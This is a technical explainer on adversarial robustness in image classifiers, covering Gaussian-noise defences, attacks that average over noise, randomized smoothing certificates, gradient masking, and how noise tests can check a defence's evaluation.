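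When the Gaussian noise is heavy, an attack can work better if it averages gradients over several noise draws at each step. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, aiming for a particular wrong label. At σ = 0.25, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for long enough. At σ = 0.5, PGD succeeded on 34.8 per cent of images with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, and on 40.3 per cent with 100 steps and ten draws per step, which takes the same number of gradients.

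Gao and colleagues also explain why strong noise looks like a defence. In their simplest model, an "image" is one number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier checks the number's sign. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1, to represent the shift that many random transformations cause in the input. The next table shows the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack that moves each number by 0.5.

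| Classifier | Right without attack | Still right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The noisy classifier gets fewer attacked images right in total, although the last column, the usual measure of robustness, makes noise look helpful. It scores well there because it already misclassifies many borderline images before the attack begins. Retraining and voting restore the accuracy but remove the apparent robustness. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off under similar assumptions.

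The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. Before the network was fine-tuned on noisy images, targeted attacks almost never succeeded at σ = 0.3 or above. They succeeded far more often afterward, but without fine-tuning the defended network isn't accurate enough to use.

Training on noise can't improve the model's boundary, which is already in the best place. But a real network's boundary may lie needlessly close to the images, and noise training can then add some protection that averaging doesn't remove.

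### Proposals from 2026

Two papers from June 2026 still use added noise as a defence, and only one reports tests with averaging attacks. Stalder and colleagues add Gaussian noise and then apply a bilateral filter, during both training and use. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour, which removes grain but keeps edges. The table shows the accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

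| Defence | Clean images | Attack without averaging | Attack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Averaging halved the benefit of both the noise and the combination. The remaining benefit is still far above zero, so the trade-off described by Gao and colleagues doesn't fully explain the results. Part of the remaining benefit probably comes from training on the noise. The filter may also contribute, since averaging counters random gradients but not gradients that a repeated filter has made less informative.

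The same preparation worked better on top of adversarial training. It raised a Wide ResNet's score under AutoAttack from 58.3 to 67.2 per cent, but only to 62.4 per cent under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. The gain is therefore about 4 percentage points rather than 9, and the score on clean images fell by about 1 point. Stalder and colleagues trained each large network only once because of the cost, so they can't tell how much of the 4-point gain is due to chance.

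Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add the noise inside the network instead. They record how the activations of one layer change when the image changes, inject Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations, and then retrain the later layers. They attacked a small Fashion-MNIST network with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. At a budget of 0.16, accuracy was 33 per cent with correlated noise, 4 per cent with independent noise of equal total variance, and zero without noise.

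The correlations can come from the network's response to plain Gaussian noise instead of from an attack. Noise patterned on that response gave 33 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.18, compared with 25 per cent for noise patterned on AutoPGD. This makes the method simpler, because setting it up doesn't require crafting attacks.

Preble and colleagues do not report an attack that averages over the noise, and the results of Stalder and colleagues suggest that such an attack could remove much of the gain. Even on the published figures, the method is weaker than adversarial training, keeping 57 per cent accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 74 per cent for adversarial training. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, motivated by the variability of neurons in the brain. Their paper is much weaker evidence about security than the paper on filters.

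### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses noise in a way that no attack can average away, because the average is the classifier. Start with an ordinary network f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f would return most often over all possible noisy copies x + η, with η drawn at a fixed σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f returns the top label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

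R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The noisy copies are then centred on x + δ instead of x, and the region where f returns the top label has a different probability. The only known fact about this region is that its probability was at least p before the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, the region that loses the most from such a shift is a half-space whose flat edge is perpendicular to δ. Its probability after the shift is

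Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and for every other region it is at least as high. The flat boundary, which is only an approximation to a network elsewhere, is the worst case here, so the result holds for any f. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about f, because a linear base classifier reaches it exactly.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the top label's share from 99 per cent to 87 per cent at worst, and one of length 0.58 could reduce it to 50 per cent. At p = 0.9 the radius is 0.32, and at p = 0.6 it is 0.06.

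In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a large number of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on its probability, for instance at 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

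New copies are needed in step 2 because choosing the label and estimating its probability from the same draws would bias the estimate upwards.

The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would be 4.35σ. Using ten times as many copies raises the maximum radius by only 14 per cent, so larger guarantees need a larger σ.

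### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained on images with noise at the same σ as in the vote. The base classifier receives only noisy images, so a network trained without noise would do badly, and noise augmentation is therefore also part of this defence.

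| σ | No required radius | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Raising σ extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but lowers accuracy on unattacked images, because the base classifier has to recognise them through more noise.

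Later work improved the base classifier and left the theorem unchanged. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by denoising, then classified the cleaned picture with a standard pretrained network. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71 per cent. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the network together form the base classifier f.

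The number of passes is the main practical obstacle. Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet image, and a diffusion model adds computation to every pass. A prediction without a certified radius needs far fewer passes, perhaps hundreds or a few thousand, but that is still too slow for a system that must classify every frame of a video.

### Why L∞ guarantees shrink in high dimension

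A guarantee against L2 perturbations gives only a weak guarantee against L∞ perturbations. An L2 radius of R covers all L∞ perturbations only up to R/√d. The radius of 0.58 from the earlier example protects a CIFAR-10 image against changes of up to 2.7 grey levels per channel. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the same radius protects against changes of up to 0.4 of a grey level, which is less than the smallest change an image file can record.

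To cover the common budget of 8/255, the certified radius would have to be 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on the photograph. The radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on the photograph. A σ of 3.2 is more than three times the whole range from black to white. Networks tolerate a larger σ on larger pictures, but certified accuracy on photographs is only 44 per cent at σ = 1, even at a radius of zero.

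A different noise distribution doesn't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a wide class of distributions that draw each channel independently. It proves that, for a given strength of noise, the largest L∞ radius these distributions can certify falls in proportion to 1/√d. Adversarial training is therefore still the more practical defence against L∞ attacks on large images, although it offers no proof of robustness.

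Gao and colleagues could successfully attack smoothed ImageNet networks without contradicting the theorem because their budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 12.2, while the guarantee at σ = 0.5 covers only norms up to 1.9.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. If an engineer certifies an image with 100,000 noisy copies and then runs f once on the clean image to save time, the certificate does not cover that answer. The base classifier can misclassify a point 0.01 away from an image whose certified radius is 0.58, because a small region of errors hardly affects the vote.

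Running f on a single noisy copy is not equivalent to taking a majority vote either. If p is 0.99, an attack of length 0.3 at σ = 0.25 can raise the share of wrong single answers to as much as 13 per cent, although the majority stays right. The small-noise defence of Byun and colleagues uses one copy at σ = 0.01, and would have a radius of at most 0.04 even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer. It works by making the attacker's measurements unreliable, so it doesn't affect an attacker who doesn't rely on them.

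A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same. The smoothed classifier can mislabel an image and provably give the same wrong label to every nearby image, which is why certified accuracy counts only the images it labels correctly. At the usual confidence level, each radius has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being too large, so up to ten of every 10,000 certified radii can be expected to be invalid.

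## What can a noise test contribute to the evaluation of a defence?

A noise test can show that the attack used to evaluate a defence isn't working, and it can give a reason to doubt that the defence has moved the decision boundary at all. It can't show that a defence works. Both uses are possible because noise needs no gradients, so a defence that spoils the gradients weakens PGD but doesn't affect the noise test.

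### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead an attack even though misclassified inputs remain nearby. A simple example is thermometer encoding, a defence examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 gives the same row, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the loss, and the gradient is zero. An ordinary PGD step uses the sign of that gradient, so it leaves the pixel unchanged. Yet raising the value to 0.71 adds another one to the row, which can change the classifier's answer.

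The defence's developers had written an attack for these encoded images, and a network without adversarial training kept 50 per cent accuracy under it at an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 grey levels. Athalye and colleagues used the exact encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced its steps with smooth ramps to compute the gradient. This method, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), reduced accuracy to zero. If a defence only cleans up the image and leaves it nearly unchanged, the attacker can use an even simpler substitute and compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

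The study examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, including thermometer encoding. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table shows four of the defences, each without adversarial training.

| Defence | Source of the masking | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
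| Thermometer encoding | Steps with no useful gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Steps with no useful gradient, and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | A very long chain of computation | 46% | 9% |

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed the input transformations and credited their strength to non-differentiability and randomness. Both properties made the attack harder to run but did not remove the errors. By contrast, Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and they could not reduce its claimed accuracy.

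### Noise as a check on the attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on size fail on some images.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- Random sampling within the budget finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss.

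The published evaluation of thermometer encoding already contained one of these signs. With adversarial training added, the network kept 80 per cent accuracy under the developers' own attack, but only 67 per cent on images crafted against a different network. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30 per cent.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that the random check use at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, with the correct norm. For an L2 budget, a tester can draw Gaussian noise and rescale each draw to length ε. For an L∞ budget, the tester can draw uniform noise between −ε and ε, which stays inside the limit, unlike Gaussian noise with σ = ε.

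The noise and attack results need to be compared image by image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PGD leaves 600 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and random draws within the same budget then cause errors on 30 of those 600. PGD failed to find errors on those 30 images, so adversarial accuracy is at most 57 per cent, not 60. It is probably much lower, because noise is such a poor way to search for errors that there are likely to be more images on which both methods missed them.

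Carlini and colleagues also describe a version for attacks that seek the smallest successful perturbation. The tester starts with random points far from the image and, after each error, accepts only errors closer to the image than the last. They suggest a few hundred thousand draws for each of about a hundred images. If a random point at a distance of 0.8 causes an error and the attack's smallest successful perturbation for the same image is 1.2, the attack needs fixing.

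Randomised defences complicate the check. A defence that gets a clean image wrong in 0.1 per cent of passes will almost certainly make at least one error in 10,000 queries, even with no perturbation. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) treats this as a weakness in its own right, since an attacker can keep resubmitting an image. But such an error is not evidence about whether PGD works. The tester can separate errors caused by the noise from those caused by the defence's randomness by fixing the defence's random values, or by counting an error only if it persists over repeated passes. Fixing the values may do little harm to the defence, since deterministic versions of the defences studied in the 2023 paper were no less robust.

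### Why finding nothing proves nothing

An attack may be failing even if random noise finds no errors within the budget ε. On a CIFAR-10 image with a flat boundary, 10,000 random draws of length ε have at least an even chance of finding an error only if the boundary lies within about 7 per cent of the budget. An attack could therefore miss errors at a fifth of the budget on every image and still pass the noise test.

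Undefended networks also pass noise tests easily, as the CIFAR-10 experiment by Sutton and colleagues showed. In a more general example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

They therefore treat the random check as a supplement. For a fuller evaluation, they advise including at least one attack that uses scores without gradients, one that uses only labels, and one crafted on a similar undefended model. Square Attack is much more sensitive than independent random draws, and it exposed gradient masking that a hundred runs of PGD had missed. However, Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 that attacks without gradients did poorly against randomised models.

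In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the absence of the five signs as sufficient evidence that a defence doesn't rely on masking, as researchers had begun to do. They argue that the signs don't cover every case, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same when they published the list of signs.

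In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) propose six indicators of a failed attack that software can compute from the attack's optimisation process, and suggest a fix for each kind of failure. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas. The 2023 paper on randomness suggests verifying an evaluation of a deterministic defence with a brute-force sweep over a grid of points in a subspace. For an evaluator with the time, both methods seem more informative than random draws, because they don't depend on noise happening to cause an error.

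### Failed defences in Gaussian noise

The second use of noise is to test the defence rather than the attack, with σ well above the attack budget. If a defence increases an image's distance from a flat decision boundary from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of noise draws misclassified at σ = 0.1 falls from 16 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A defence with a large reported gain against L2 attacks but no gain under noise therefore needs an explanation.

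Ford and colleagues applied this test to published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. They covered six kinds:

- bit-depth reduction, which stores fewer grey levels
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and rebuilds a smoother picture
- Pixel Deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones
- representation-guided denoising, which uses a trained network to clean the image
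- random resizing and padding

Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise with ten trials per point, and compared the defences with a network trained on noise with σ up to 0.4. None of the failed defences improved accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues say the developers could have discovered from such a test that their methods relied on vanishing gradients. They use "vanishing gradients" loosely, since Athalye and colleagues class the transformations and the random resizing as other kinds of gradient masking. The study by Athalye and colleagues did not include Pixel Deflection or the guided denoiser. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of both to zero.

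The result makes sense because all six defences change the image before classification but leave it looking much the same, so the boundary stays roughly where it was. This also limits what we can infer about other designs. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding had some real robustness (30 per cent), but far less than claimed (80 per cent). It would probably have done better than an undefended network in noise, and the test would not have revealed the exaggeration.

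A poor noise result can also be a false alarm. The adversarially trained MNIST network that thresholds its pixels resists small L∞ attacks but does worse than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise. The test has therefore flagged six kinds of failed defence and at least one that works, too few cases to estimate how often its results are misleading. Ford and colleagues recommend error in noise as a metric that is practical to compute, and this seems right for screening, where a poor result serves as a warning. If error in noise became a target, developers could easily game it by training on noise, and Carlini and colleagues advise against training on these general robustness tests for that reason.

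### Reading noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy together

The table gives invented results for four defences on CIFAR-10, with noise at σ = 0.1 and an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. "High" and "low" are relative to the same network without the defence.

| Result | Noise accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 40% | 0% |
| High in both | 85% | 60% |
| High in noise only | 85% | 2% |
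| High under attack only | 40% | 60% |
| Low in both | 40% | 2% |

A working defence should have high accuracy under both noise and crafted attacks, but the two results can have separate causes. Noise training could explain the 85 per cent accuracy under noise, and gradient masking could explain the 60 per cent under attack. The next step is to remove the defence's components one at a time and attack each version, then to design an attack specifically for the full defence. If doubling the number of attack steps changes the accuracy, the original attack had too few steps to converge.

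If a defence keeps accuracy high under noise but not under attack, its security claim fails at this budget, because the attack has produced images that the network misclassifies. Zhang and colleagues' network trained on uniform noise showed this pattern. Such a defence may still be useful where nobody is attacking, in which case the next step is to test it on blur, fog and other ordinary changes.

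A reviewer should worry most when a defence has high accuracy under attack but not under noise. Suppose the network misclassifies an image in 30 per cent of noise draws, but the attack finds no error. If the decision boundary were flat, it would be about 0.05 from the image, a tenth of the attack's budget, so either the attack is failing or the boundary is far from flat. A good next test is the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. It can start from the noisy images that the network already misclassifies.

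Low accuracy under both noise and attack gives no evidence that the defence helps. The defence could still produce a modest gain at attack budgets below 0.5, though the poor noise result makes this less likely. It is worth plotting accuracy at those smaller budgets before rejecting the defence. The tester should also check accuracy on clean images, because a defence that damages ordinary recognition lowers both scores.

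### What to report

Recent evaluations tend to keep the two kinds of robustness apart. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models separately for L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions, although its corruption score averages Gaussian noise with fog, blur and the rest. PRBench and Lee and colleagues also reported noise and attacks separately in 2025. The misprinted noise levels in Lee and colleagues' curves show how much depends on the details. A report that others can check should state:

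- **Pixel scale and σ.** This includes whether σ applies before or after any rescaling of the pixels inside the network.
- **Clipping and storage.** This includes any rounding to 8 bits and whether the noisy images passed through JPEG files.
- **Draws and confidence interval.** At 85 per cent accuracy on 1,000 images with one draw each, the 95 per cent interval is about 83 to 87. Ten draws per image are not equivalent to 10,000 images, because draws on the same image tend to succeed or fail together.
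- **Matched norm.** The report should give the norm in which noise and attack have equal size, and say whether every draw stays within the budget.
- **Attack and settings.** These are the norm, budget, number of steps, step size, restarts and any averaging over randomness. The step size is easy to overlook. With a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.1, Gao and colleagues defeated the defence of Guo and colleagues on 99.0 per cent of images using 1,000 gradient computations, where an earlier attack had used 30,000.
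- **Worst result for each image.** If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, each one alone suggests 50 per cent accuracy. Counting an image as correct only if it survives both gives the right figure, which is zero.
- **Undefended baseline.** Clean, noise and adversarial accuracy for the same network without the defence show how much of each score the defence accounts for.
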